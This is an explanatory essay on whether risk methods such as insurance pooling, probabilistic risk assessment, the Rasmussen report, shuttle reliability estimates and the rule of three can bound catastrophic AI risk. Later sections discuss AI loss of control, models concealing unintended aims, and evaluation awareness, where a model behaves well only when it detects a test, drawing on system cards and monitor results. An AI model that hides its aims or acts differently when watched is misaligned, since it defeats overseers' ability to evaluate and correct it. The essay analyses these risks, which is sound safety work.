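# Can risk-management methods handle catastrophic AI risk that cannot be measured?

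## What does risk management assume, and why might AI catastrophe not fit?

Engineers, insurers, companies and regulators use risk management to identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely it is and how bad it would be, and reduce the danger to a level they will accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides the process into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. For safety work, it uses the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

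Governments now want AI companies to apply methods of this kind to catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a very large scale. The most extreme form is existential risk, which means human extinction or an equally permanent loss. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that AI developers signed at the Seoul summit all call for such assessments but largely leave the method open. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe on that scale, and specialists' estimates of its probability differ by a factor of hundreds. Some of the methods may still carry over. Which ones do depends on what they need in order to work, and this is easiest to see in a case where they work well.

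### Motor insurance

Suppose an insurer has 100,000 motor policies, each driver has a 5% chance of making a claim this year, and each claim costs $4,000 (the figures are invented). The insurer doesn't know who will crash, but it can expect about 5,000 claims. If the crashes are independent, the standard deviation of that count is √(100,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 69 claims, which is 1.4% of the expected total. Claims will therefore come to very nearly $20 million, which a premium of $200 plus a margin covers. With only ten policies, the insurer would expect half a claim with a standard deviation of 0.69, and it would be gambling. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) observed that a business that groups enough ventures can turn losses it cannot foresee individually into a fixed cost.

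The $200 is probability times severity, and this product is meaningful because the insurer pools many contracts. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $200 million has the same product. An insurer with a great many contracts of each kind can treat the two alike, because it will pay about $200 per contract either way. Somebody who faces the one-in-a-million gamble once will lose either nothing or $200 million. Decision theorists also defend multiplying in one-off choices, with utilities in place of dollars and degrees of belief in place of frequencies. Their defence rests on axioms about consistent preferences, which don't help to find the probability.

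The insurer's calculation is reliable only if several conditions hold. The policies must resemble one another. Knight repeats a textbook warning about American soldiers in the Philippines, whose death rate was lower than that of the population at home. The difference was not evidence about the climate, because the population at home included the old and the sick. The claims must also be close to independent. If the correlation between any two drivers' claims were only 0.01, the standard deviation would rise from 69 claims to about 2,180, eliminating the insurer's comfortable margin. Next year's cars and roads must be much like last year's. The insurer needs a fairly complete list of what can happen (dents, thefts, injuries, deaths), and it needs staged accidents to be rare. Finally, money must be able to repair the loss or at least compensate for it, so that everyone is still there next year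 to pay a corrected premium.

Three tools depend on these conditions. The first is frequency data, such as an airline's count of pump failures per flight hour. The second is the tolerable-risk limit, the highest rate a regulator will accept. The third is cost-benefit analysis, which compares the price of an improvement with the losses it prevents. If a $30 device cuts a driver's chance of a $4,000 claim from 5% to 4%, it saves $40 in expected losses and is worth buying. Without some estimate of the rate, the regulator can't tell whether a risk is within the limit, and the analyst can't calculate what reducing it is worth.

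### Risk and uncertainty

Knight classified probabilities by their basis. A gambler can calculate the odds of a die from its construction, which Knight called a priori probability. A fire insurer gets statistical probability by counting fires. An estimate rests on neither calculation nor counting. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to expand a factory, a situation "so entirely unique" that no table of similar cases could give the chance of being wrong. The manufacturer will still form a judgment, and even judge how far to trust it, and can express both as fractions. Knight thought it "meaningless and fatally misleading" to treat such a fraction as an objective probability.

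*Frank Hyneman Knight*, an entry in The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics, gives the distinction between risk and uncertainty that most people now use. People can determine the probability of a risk and so insure against it, but nobody can know the probability of an outcome that is uncertain. In this narrow sense, a danger is a risk only if people know its possible outcomes and their probabilities well enough to calculate with them.

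Knight's original distinction between risk and uncertainty is less strict than the short version. He held that cases range by degrees from those with many similar examples to those that are unique, and that the pure extremes probably never occur. He also noticed that we can assess someone's judgment about a factory extension by checking how often that person's earlier judgments were right, instead of collecting other factory extensions. Taking a forecaster seriously about an unprecedented event requires something like this track record. But the record is useful only to the extent that the earlier questions resemble the new one, and Knight himself tied a person's reliability to a more or less definite field.

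Engineers and statisticians also distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. Knight gives the example of an urn of red and black balls. One person knows only the two colors, while another knows that there are three red balls for every black one. If both have to bet on red, the first must treat the chances as equal, while the second can put them at 75%. The second person's remaining uncertainty is aleatory, and no further study of the urn would remove it. The first person's ignorance of the proportions is epistemic, and counting the balls would end it.

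Two people can therefore give the same probability for different reasons. Suppose one person knows that an urn is half red, and another has no idea of the mix and treats every proportion as equally likely. Both put the chance of drawing a red ball at 50%. Then ten draws in a row come up red, with the ball put back each time. The first person stays at 50%, while the second should move to 11/12, about 92%.

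Most of the uncertainty about an AI catastrophe looks epistemic. A given training method presumably either does or doesn't produce a system that follows its instructions even when it could get away with ignoring them, but nobody yet knows how to find out reliably which is true. Pooling doesn't reduce this kind of uncertainty, because if the training method has a flaw, every copy of the system has it. A million copies may therefore behave more like one driver than like a million separate drivers.

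Someone who doesn't know the mix of colours in the urn might also doubt that it contains only balls. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the probabilities, on the model that would supply them, or on the list of possible outcomes. Jackson and colleagues find deep uncertainty in the literature on catastrophic AI risk, where specialists dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values to put into them. Some formal methods can express such ignorance without a single probability. Dempster-Shafer theory, for example, gives a lower figure, called belief, and an upper figure, called plausibility.

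### The conditions that fail

Jackson and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that large language models can write sophisticated code, find software vulnerabilities, manipulate people into giving up access, and carry out complex, multi-step plans on their own. Ziosi and colleagues write that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, already makes sophisticated offensive cyber operations possible.

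There are no past cases of AI catastrophe, but risk can sometimes be estimated without them. Nuclear engineers estimated the odds of reactor accidents that had never happened by breaking them into smaller failures and combining the probabilities, a technique called probabilistic risk assessment. This technique requires a list of the ways a system can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that engineers can specify and bound that list for nuclear power and aviation but not for frontier AI, because AI systems have general abilities and work in open-ended surroundings. A language model can also fail in a way that hides the error, whereas a cracked pipe rarely goes unnoticed for long. Ziosi and colleagues identify a related difficulty at the planning stage. Safety standards call for organisations to state what a product is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it, but most organisations do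 not systematically list the misuses of a system whose abilities vary with the prompt and the tools attached to it.

AI systems also keep changing. A pump of a given design will be the same next year, so its failure record stays useful, but ten years of AI records may cover ten different systems. A new AI model may have abilities that no test of its predecessor looked for, and Jackson and colleagues warn that such improvements can suddenly shift the odds of harm.

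Metal fatigue proceeds at the same pace whether or not an inspector is watching, but attackers look for weak points in the defence, so the chance of failure depends partly on what they know about it. In some scenarios the AI system itself evades the safeguards. The 22 experts at the workshop behind the paper by Jackson and colleagues also raised the problem of evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested. If that happens often, a clean test result is much weaker evidence of how the model behaves outside the test.

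Another assumption is that recovery is possible. Motor insurance works by trial and error, which requires people to be left to pay, claim and adjust the premium. Extinction would leave nobody to do this. A lesser catastrophe would leave survivors who could learn from it, though the losses might be too large for anyone to compensate.

None of these failures is unique to AI. Counter-terrorism analysts deal with adversaries, and epidemiologists study pathogens that mutate. But those fields have at least some past cases to work from, while the worst AI scenarios combine all of these failures and have no past cases.

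### Misuse and loss of control

The conditions fail more badly for some kinds of catastrophe than for others. In a misuse catastrophe, people use AI to do harm, for instance to attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. In a loss of control, an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they can no longer correct or stop it.

Misuse of AI has partial precedents. People attacked networks long before they had AI, so an analyst can start from the historical rate of attacks, the share that succeeded and the damage they did, and then estimate how much AI adds to each. Jackson and colleagues describe work of this kind on cyber attacks and list its weaknesses. Reports are selective and seldom record whether the attacker used AI. As AI spreads among attackers, the record of unaided attacks, which serves as the baseline, stops growing. More severe attacks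 also have fewer precedents, so a long history of ordinary intrusions gives only weak guidance about an attack that brings down a country's power supply. Even so, the analyst knows roughly what attackers are, what they want and what obstacles they face.

Loss of control has no historical rate for AI to increase. Estimating the risk depends on new quantities, such as the chance that training leaves a system with aims its developers did not intend, or the chance that the system conceals those aims until it is too late to intervene. Laboratory tests can show a model getting round a restriction, which is evidence that the behaviour is possible. Turning that evidence into a yearly probability of catastrophe requires a theory of how the behaviour grows with ability and opportunity, and people disagree about that theory. Jackson and colleagues confine their agenda to catastrophic misuse and "subsets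 of the risk of loss of control", which seems to be about as far as the methods currently reach.

### Threat or risk between states

How a government describes a danger affects how it can work with a rival to address it. Scholars of international relations use the word securitization for presenting an issue as an existential threat that calls for exceptional measures. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, used the case of climate change to argue that politicians can instead present an issue as a risk, which he called riskification. A threat causes harm directly and calls for defense, whereas a risk lies in the conditions that make harm possible, which call for long-term precautionary governance. Corry insisted that riskification is distinct from securitization and has its own dangers.

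Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, looked for threat language and risk language in 25 American texts about AI. They call the second kind "risk-based securitization", which blurs the distinction Corry wanted to draw. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which mentions China 696 times, passages about militarization made up 10.67% of the coded material and passages about regulation 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, the shares were 1.60% and 20.32%. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that risk language suits cooperation better, because threat language encourages a race and could, at the extreme, tempt a state to strike a rival's data centres. Their counts measure only the language used in one country, so their conclusion about policy rests on argument. They also point out that acting for national security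 can benefit rivals, as when a state protects both itself and them by restricting AI models' abilities in biology. Nor does strong language always lead to strong measures. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012) describes how apocalyptic language about the climate mostly led to piecemeal, technocratic risk management.

The question became practical in September 2026, when fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). After the meeting, analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) called AI a shared risk but saw competition ahead. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.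 In the simplest version of such a calculation, racing brings an advantage worth A but adds a probability p of a disaster with loss L, so restraint is better when p × L is larger than A. Nobody can measure p, so a government will probably rely instead on whether it sees AI as a common hazard or a rival's weapon, the choice Yang (2026) presents in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*. The two sides may be able to cooperate in some areas without agreeing on p. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggest starting with verification methods and shared protocols.

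### Two charges against numbers

One criticism of putting a number on such a danger is false precision, which means stating a number more exactly than the evidence allows. A 3.7% chance of extinction looks like an entry in an accident table, though it may be one person's judgment. Knight had already complained that an estimate takes the same form as a counted frequency. But his urn example also supports a reply to this criticism. A person who has to bet will act on some odds, stated or not, and a government that lets a dangerous project go ahead is acting on some view of the danger. Stating the number at least lets others dispute it. This reply justifies giving a number, but it does little to justify including a decimal place or leaving out the range.

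The other charge is that numbers make people feel less urgency. Corry's distinction suggests how this could happen. When officials handle an issue as a risk, it gets a programme and a review date, and the sense that somebody must act now may fade. People may also take a small percentage as permission to carry on. Experiments can test these claims because they are about how people react. They are also separate from the charge of false precision, since even a well-founded probability could make readers complacent.

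## How did engineers put odds on failures that had never happened?

In the early 1970s, no American water-cooled power reactor had melted its core, so nobody could work out the odds of a meltdown by counting past ones. Engineers did have records of smaller failures, such as pumps that didn't start, valves that stuck and power lines that went down. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) uses two kinds of diagram to turn these records into odds for a meltdown.

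### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree runs forward in time. The analyst starts from a mishap, such as a burst cooling pipe, and asks about each safety system in the order the plant would need them. Is there electric power? Do the emergency pumps deliver water? Does the containment building hold? Each question splits the tree in two, and each path from the burst pipe to the end of a branch is one accident sequence. The analyst calculates the probability of a sequence by multiplying the frequency of burst pipes by the chance of each later failure, given what has already gone wrong on that path.

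To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with the failure of one system and works backward through its possible causes, and the causes of those, until reaching parts with recorded failure rates. Gates show how causes combine. At an AND gate, all the causes must occur, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities if they are independent. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, so the analyst can approximate the total by adding the probabilities if they are small.

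Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps. Either can cool the core alone, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. Cooling fails only if both pumps fail, so an AND gate joins the two failures. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that stops both. A technician may have left both outlet valves shut, or both pumps may contain seals from the same bad batch. A shared cause then stops both pumps once in 10,000 demands. They can also fail independently on the same demand, but the chance of that is 0.0009 × 0.0009, less than one in a million. The total is about one in 10,000, a hundred times worse than the first answer. A third pump would lower the first answer to one in a billion, but it would barely change the second if the shared cause stops all three.

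Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards that the analyst counted as independent. Its effect on the system's failure rate depends on the rest of the tree. If both pumps draw their water through a single valve that sticks once in 1,000 demands, the system fails about once in 1,000 demands when the pumps are independent, and about 1.1 times in 1,000 when they share a cause. The shared cause raises the failure rate by only a tenth because the valve already causes most of the failures.

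### The Rasmussen report

According to Jackson and colleagues, the first large-scale use of both diagrams was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, started the study in 1972, and 60 people spent three years and about $4 million on it. Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had varied widely. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC's Stephen Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

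Rasmussen's team analysed two plants, one of each main American design, and applied the results to the 100 reactors they expected to be running by about 1980. For one of the plants, the event trees contained about 130,000 conceivable sequences. The team threw out those that made no physical sense, such as pumps starting in a plant without electricity, which left about 650. They then dropped sequences that were far less likely than others with a similar release of radioactivity, leaving 78. They used fault trees, typically with several thousand components each, to estimate the probabilities of system failure.

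The failure rates for those components came largely from other industries, because reactors had not run long enough to provide them. These rates were uncertain by a factor of three to ten or more, and data on human error were even sparser. The team left sabotage out of the calculation because they could find no convincing way to estimate its probability. The same problem arises with the misuse of AI.

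The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had warned that nobody could accurately predict the reliability of major new systems. Rasmussen's team replied that reactor systems were not new in the relevant sense, because their pumps, pipes and relays were much like those in other plants. The team could compare its predictions with experience for two safety systems, and both predictions were right to within about a factor of two. A British reliability service reported similar accuracy for some 50 pieces of equipment. These results are decent evidence for borrowing failure rates in this way, but only for systems that fail often enough to check. The probability of a core melt is a sum over many accident sequences, and the probability of most sequences is a product of several such numbers. The team had nothing to check that total against.

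The team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an upper bound of 3 in 10,000. This was much higher than the one in a million that people had often quoted before. Large pipe breaks, the accident that regulators worried about most, accounted for only about a tenth of the total. Small leaks contributed more, and so did transients, which are disturbances, such as a loss of outside power, that require the reactor to shut down. Human error was an important cause of failure in many safety systems.

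Most readers knew the study only from its executive summary, which compared reactors with other dangers. It put the yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people, with 100 reactors running, at one in a million, the same as the chance of a meteorite killing 1,000 people in an American town or city. Nobody had seen either event, and the team calculated both probabilities.

The comparison counted only the people who would die soon after the accident. For an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor per year, the team estimated fewer than ten such deaths, but 170 fatal cancers a year for a few decades afterwards. Over thirty years, that would be about 5,000 deaths. The summary included the cancer figures in a later table, next to the 17,000 cancer deaths a year that would be normal in a population of that size. Still, a reader who remembered only the meteorite comparison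 would have a poor idea of how much harm a bad accident could do.

The AEC's regulatory staff had reviewed a draft in 1974, and their director, Muntzing, reported in *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that they substantially agreed that the risk was very low. When the final version came out in October 1975, the newly created Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) called it "a soundly based and impressive work" in a press release. Critics outside government responded with works such as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), and Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with misgivings, especially about the summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

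### What the reviewers accepted and rejected

The group's seven members included past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues called the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated". They found that the data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and the treatment of failures with a common cause was inadequate. They also found errors that overstated the risk. Rasmussen's team had used many of the cautious assumptions that regulators prefer, and had given operators little credit for improvising in an emergency.

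The finding about uncertainty met little resistance. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a 1979 broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed with it. Analysts on the industry's side argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study's estimates were most likely too high by a factor of 12, but they also thought its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

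Completeness was harder to settle. Rasmussen's team had acknowledged that nobody could prove they had found every accident sequence, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would change the total much. Of the 78 leading sequences, 51 needed no more than one safety system to fail, and a single fault, like the valve in the pump example, was usually enough to make that system fail. The team argued that linking the other failures through common causes could therefore add little.

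Lewis and colleagues were not convinced, because this reasoning covers only the sequences that the analysts kept after screening. A fire or an earthquake could make a sequence likely even though the analysts had discarded it as too improbable.

A fire in March 1975 had shown how this could happen. A worker's mistake started it among the electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and it disabled safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. At the worst point, the only source of fresh cooling water was a pump meant for another purpose and too small to rely on for long. The staff repaired the relief valves in time and shut the reactor down safely. The Rasmussen report had not listed fire as an important cause of accidents.

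Rasmussen's team added an analysis of the fire to their final version and estimated a 1 in 300 chance that it would have led to a core melt. The reviewers criticized one step in this calculation. Four relief valves had failed after five and a half hours, and the team wanted to know how likely they were to fail sooner. They assumed that valves fail at random, at a constant rate, with an average life of five and a half hours, which gives a probability of 1 − 1/e, or 63%. But the valves had stopped because they ran on compressed air and the air had run out. Lewis and colleagues remarked that the same reasoning would give a car that has gone 250 miles on one tank a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next. The formula works for parts that fail at random, but engineers need to check that they do before using it.

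One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, questioned in a footnote whether PRA could ever justify high confidence that core melts are much rarer than the operating record alone could show. If he was right, a calculated probability of one in a million deserves little trust when the record can only rule out rates of one in a thousand or higher. Nobody on the panel refuted this, and it is probably the most important objection to using PRA on unprecedented catastrophes.

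On 18 January 1979, the NRC accepted the review. Its chairman sent Congress a statement withdrawing any past endorsement of the executive summary (Hendrie, 1979). The commissioners no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable, but they still supported wider use of PRA. They told staff they could use the study's numbers to compare designs or accident sequences, if they took the criticisms into account, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision.

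It makes sense to trust the comparisons more than the total. If an analyst overestimates every pump's failure rate by a factor of five, the total will be wrong, but the ranking of two sequences that both depend on pumps may well stay the same. An analyst can also find a weak point without a complete list of possible accidents. Rasmussen's team discovered a weakness in the check valves of some reactors, and Lewis and colleagues noted in 1978 that the affected plants had already dealt with it. That repair would be just as worthwhile even if the team had overlooked some other accident and its total was therefore too low.

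### Three Mile Island and the later record

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the normal flow of water to its steam generators. The reactor shut down as intended, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

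The accident combined a transient, a small leak and human error. Rasmussen's team had identified all three as important, and six months before the accident Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC gave them too little attention in its research and regulation. Little radioactivity escaped, consistent with the study's prediction that most core melts would do little harm outside the plant.

The accident at Three Mile Island was evidence against the central estimate of 1 in 20,000, but it didn't refute it. Lewis and colleagues had counted about 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt in that time is 1.5%, and at the study's upper bound it is about 9%.

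The world's power reactors have now accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, and five large ones have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is about 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, five times the study's central estimate but slightly below its upper bound of 3 in 10,000.

How damaging this is depends on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, we should expect one melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The chance of three or more independent accidents in that time would be about 8%, which is unlucky but believable. The chance of five or more would be about 0.4%. But the three melts at Fukushima were not independent, since one tsunami knocked out the power supplies for all three reactors. Lewis and colleagues had listed tsunamis among the events that could cause common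 failures. Rasmussen's team had considered tidal waves and judged them unlikely to affect the overall risk, because American plants had to be designed to withstand them.

The comparison has other flaws. The study covered American water-cooled reactors of the early 1970s, while Chernobyl was a Soviet design that used graphite and had no comparable containment building. The industry changed equipment and training after Three Mile Island, so the record mixes plants with different risks. Counting partial melts in small and experimental reactors would raise the rate. With so few accidents, we can't tell from the record whether the right figure for the plants Rasmussen's team studied was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 5,000. The record does suggest that one in a million was much too low, and it fits poorly with the industry-side view that 1 in 20,000 was 12 times too high.

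### The space shuttle

Rasmussen's team had taken their methods partly from NASA, which did not use them to calculate probabilities. In a June 1975 letter that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission printed with the study, NASA's administrator James Fletcher called fault trees and event trees effective. But the agency flew few similar missions and changed the hardware after each failure, so it had too little data to estimate probabilities.

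A less flattering explanation is that NASA's leaders feared what numerical estimates would do to the programme. According to an often-repeated account, they dropped such estimates after the contractor General Electric calculated in the 1960s that an Apollo crew had less than a 5% chance of landing on the Moon and returning safely. Both explanations could be true. If the account is accurate, NASA also had a good reason to distrust the calculation. Six of the seven crews that set out to land did so and came home, so the estimate must have been far too pessimistic, at least for the spacecraft that eventually flew.

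NASA still had no agreed estimate of the odds of losing a shuttle when Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated, asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the odds at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put them at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

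Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had already made an estimate from experience. He found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. That count included new designs whose faults engineers later corrected, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets. He thought NASA might get the rate below 1 in 100 by choosing and inspecting parts with special care, but he doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time. The shuttle had two boosters, so even a rate of 1 in 100 for each would mean about 1 in 50 per flight.

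NASA officials rejected this record because it came from unmanned rockets. In a 1985 safety analysis for missions that would carry plutonium power supplies, they wrote that because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials also wrote that NASA used numerical probabilities for unmanned flights but relied on "engineering judgment" for manned ones. Yet the working engineers put the probability of failure about a thousand times higher than managers did.

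Estimates for the shuttle's main engines had a similar spread. Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. NASA engineers at the Marshall centre said 1 in 300, an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100, and NASA management again said 1 in 100,000.

Feynman made a rough estimate. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and three in the second. Engineers had fixed many of the causes, but he thought it reasonable to expect at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, so the chance was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known problems that engineers had not solved. The calculation is crude, but unlike with the 1 in 100,000 figure, anyone can see where the number came from and dispute it.

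NASA officials had also misread their own warnings. After an earlier flight, engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The beam was not designed to crack at all, so the crack means the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing. Nobody understood why the erosion was worse on some flights than on others, so nobody could say it would stop at a third next time. A mathematical model of the erosion did not help much, since actual erosion could easily be twice what the fitted curve predicted.

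Feynman's findings appeared as Appendix F of the commission's report. According to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*, the commission's chairman, William Rogers, tried to get him to tone them down, and Feynman threatened to resign if the commission left them out.

Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in 2003, the second shuttle lost in the 135 flights before NASA retired the fleet in 2011. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure had been right, and about 39% if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 had been right.

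Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. NASA later used PRA to reconstruct how the risk had changed over the programme, and estimated it at about 1 in 10 for the first missions and about 1 in 90 for the last. NASA made these estimates with hindsight, knowing about the O-rings and the insulating foam that led to the loss of Columbia. The 1 in 10 estimate may be somewhat too high, because if every flight had carried that risk, the chance of all 24 flights before the Challenger disaster returning safely would have been only about 8%.

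Better fault trees would not have settled the disagreement between NASA's managers and engineers. Ullian based his estimate on little more than a count of past launches, and officials set it aside. The NRC had made the opposite mistake in 1975, when it publicised a low estimate based on much weaker evidence. Both agencies preferred the number that made their programme look safe. But after a congressman complained, the NRC let outsiders check the work and corrected itself before an accident forced it to.

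## How much can a record without catastrophe prove?

Frank von Hippel doubted that any calculation could show core melts to be much rarer than the operating record alone could. If an accident has never happened, it is easy to calculate how rare the record alone can prove it to be, but the result is usually less rare than we would hope.

### The rule of three

Suppose every trial of an activity has the same unknown probability p of ending in catastrophe, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any p that would make that record less than 5% likely, so the highest p they can't rule out solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the highest p they can't rule out is about 3/n, a result known as the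 rule of three.

If AI companies released 1,000 models without a catastrophe, the record would rule out only a risk above 0.3% per release. Showing that the risk is below one in a million would take three million such releases. The 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger ruled out only a risk above about 12% per flight.

The 0.3% is an upper bound, and the true risk could be zero. But if the risk is 0.3% per release, the next 1,000 releases have a 95% chance of including at least one catastrophe. Someone who treated every possible probability of catastrophe as equally likely beforehand would put the risk of the next release at 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. Someone with good reasons to think the danger tiny could defend a much lower figure after the same 1,000 releases, but that figure would rest almost entirely on those reasons rather than on the record.

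### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft makers faced this problem when they gave computers control of flight. Some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*). By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand computers running day and night would still need about 342 years.

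Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the limit of what anyone can achieve or demonstrate. A Bayesian calculation justifies no more confidence than the rule of three. If an engineer treats every failure rate as equally likely beforehand and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is t/(t + t), or 50%. For example, after a year of testing without a failure, the chance of a second year without one is 50%.

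Ricky Butler and George Finelli, at NASA, reached a similar conclusion in 1993. They considered testing software as a black box, and also a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the computer uses the majority result. Engineers can multiply the versions' failure probabilities, as with the two reactor pumps, only if the versions fail independently. They would first have to show that the versions don't share mistakes, but joint failures would be too rare to show up in any practical test.

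Regulators approved such software anyway. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The software was not necessarily dangerous, but regulators had to rely on how carefully engineers had designed and checked it, because no feasible test could show that it met the target.

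### Models that change and models that notice

Butler and Finelli could assume that the program being tested was the one that would be used in flight, but each AI release is a different system. If only 20 of a thousand releases were capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the other 980 provide almost no evidence about the danger, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 14%.

Even similar models can behave differently in safety tests. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. The group's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that ran without the external filters OpenAI normally adds. This variant rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, although earlier models tested the same way had refused more often. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every such request. The versions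 with full safeguards had refused throughout, so only one layer of protection had failed, but nobody could have inferred that failure from the previous model's results.

Developers can run many more tests than they can release models. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on safety tests, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks and had the new model produce the next step of each. An automated monitor flagged no cases at the highest severity level, which means misbehaviour as part of a broader plan. If the monitor misses nothing and the tasks resemble real use, the rule of three puts the rate below about 1 in 18,000, which still allows up to about 55 cases per million tasks.

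The second assumption is shakier. If a driver brakes for every speed camera, more cameras of the same kind won't show how fast the driver goes elsewhere. Suppose that a model misbehaves only when it doesn't detect a test, and that it detects 90% of tests. Then only 1,000 of 10,000 clean tests are informative, and the upper bound rises tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.3%. The bound could be much higher in practice, because the model probably doesn't detect tests at random. Tests that offer a chance to do something catastrophic may be especially likely to look staged. If the model detects all of those, none of the tests are informative about catastrophic behaviour.

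In the replayed tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested 9.6% of the time, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. OpenAI put more weight on another check. A second model, asked to pick the real continuation from a pair, chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is decent evidence that ordinary coding tasks can look real, but it is much less reassuring about staged tests of deception. Apollo Research ran six of these tests and found that the model voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its short evaluation were not substantial evidence either way.

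OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, while results on most alignment tests stayed about the same. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. He may be right, but signs of awareness don't establish that awareness changed the scores.

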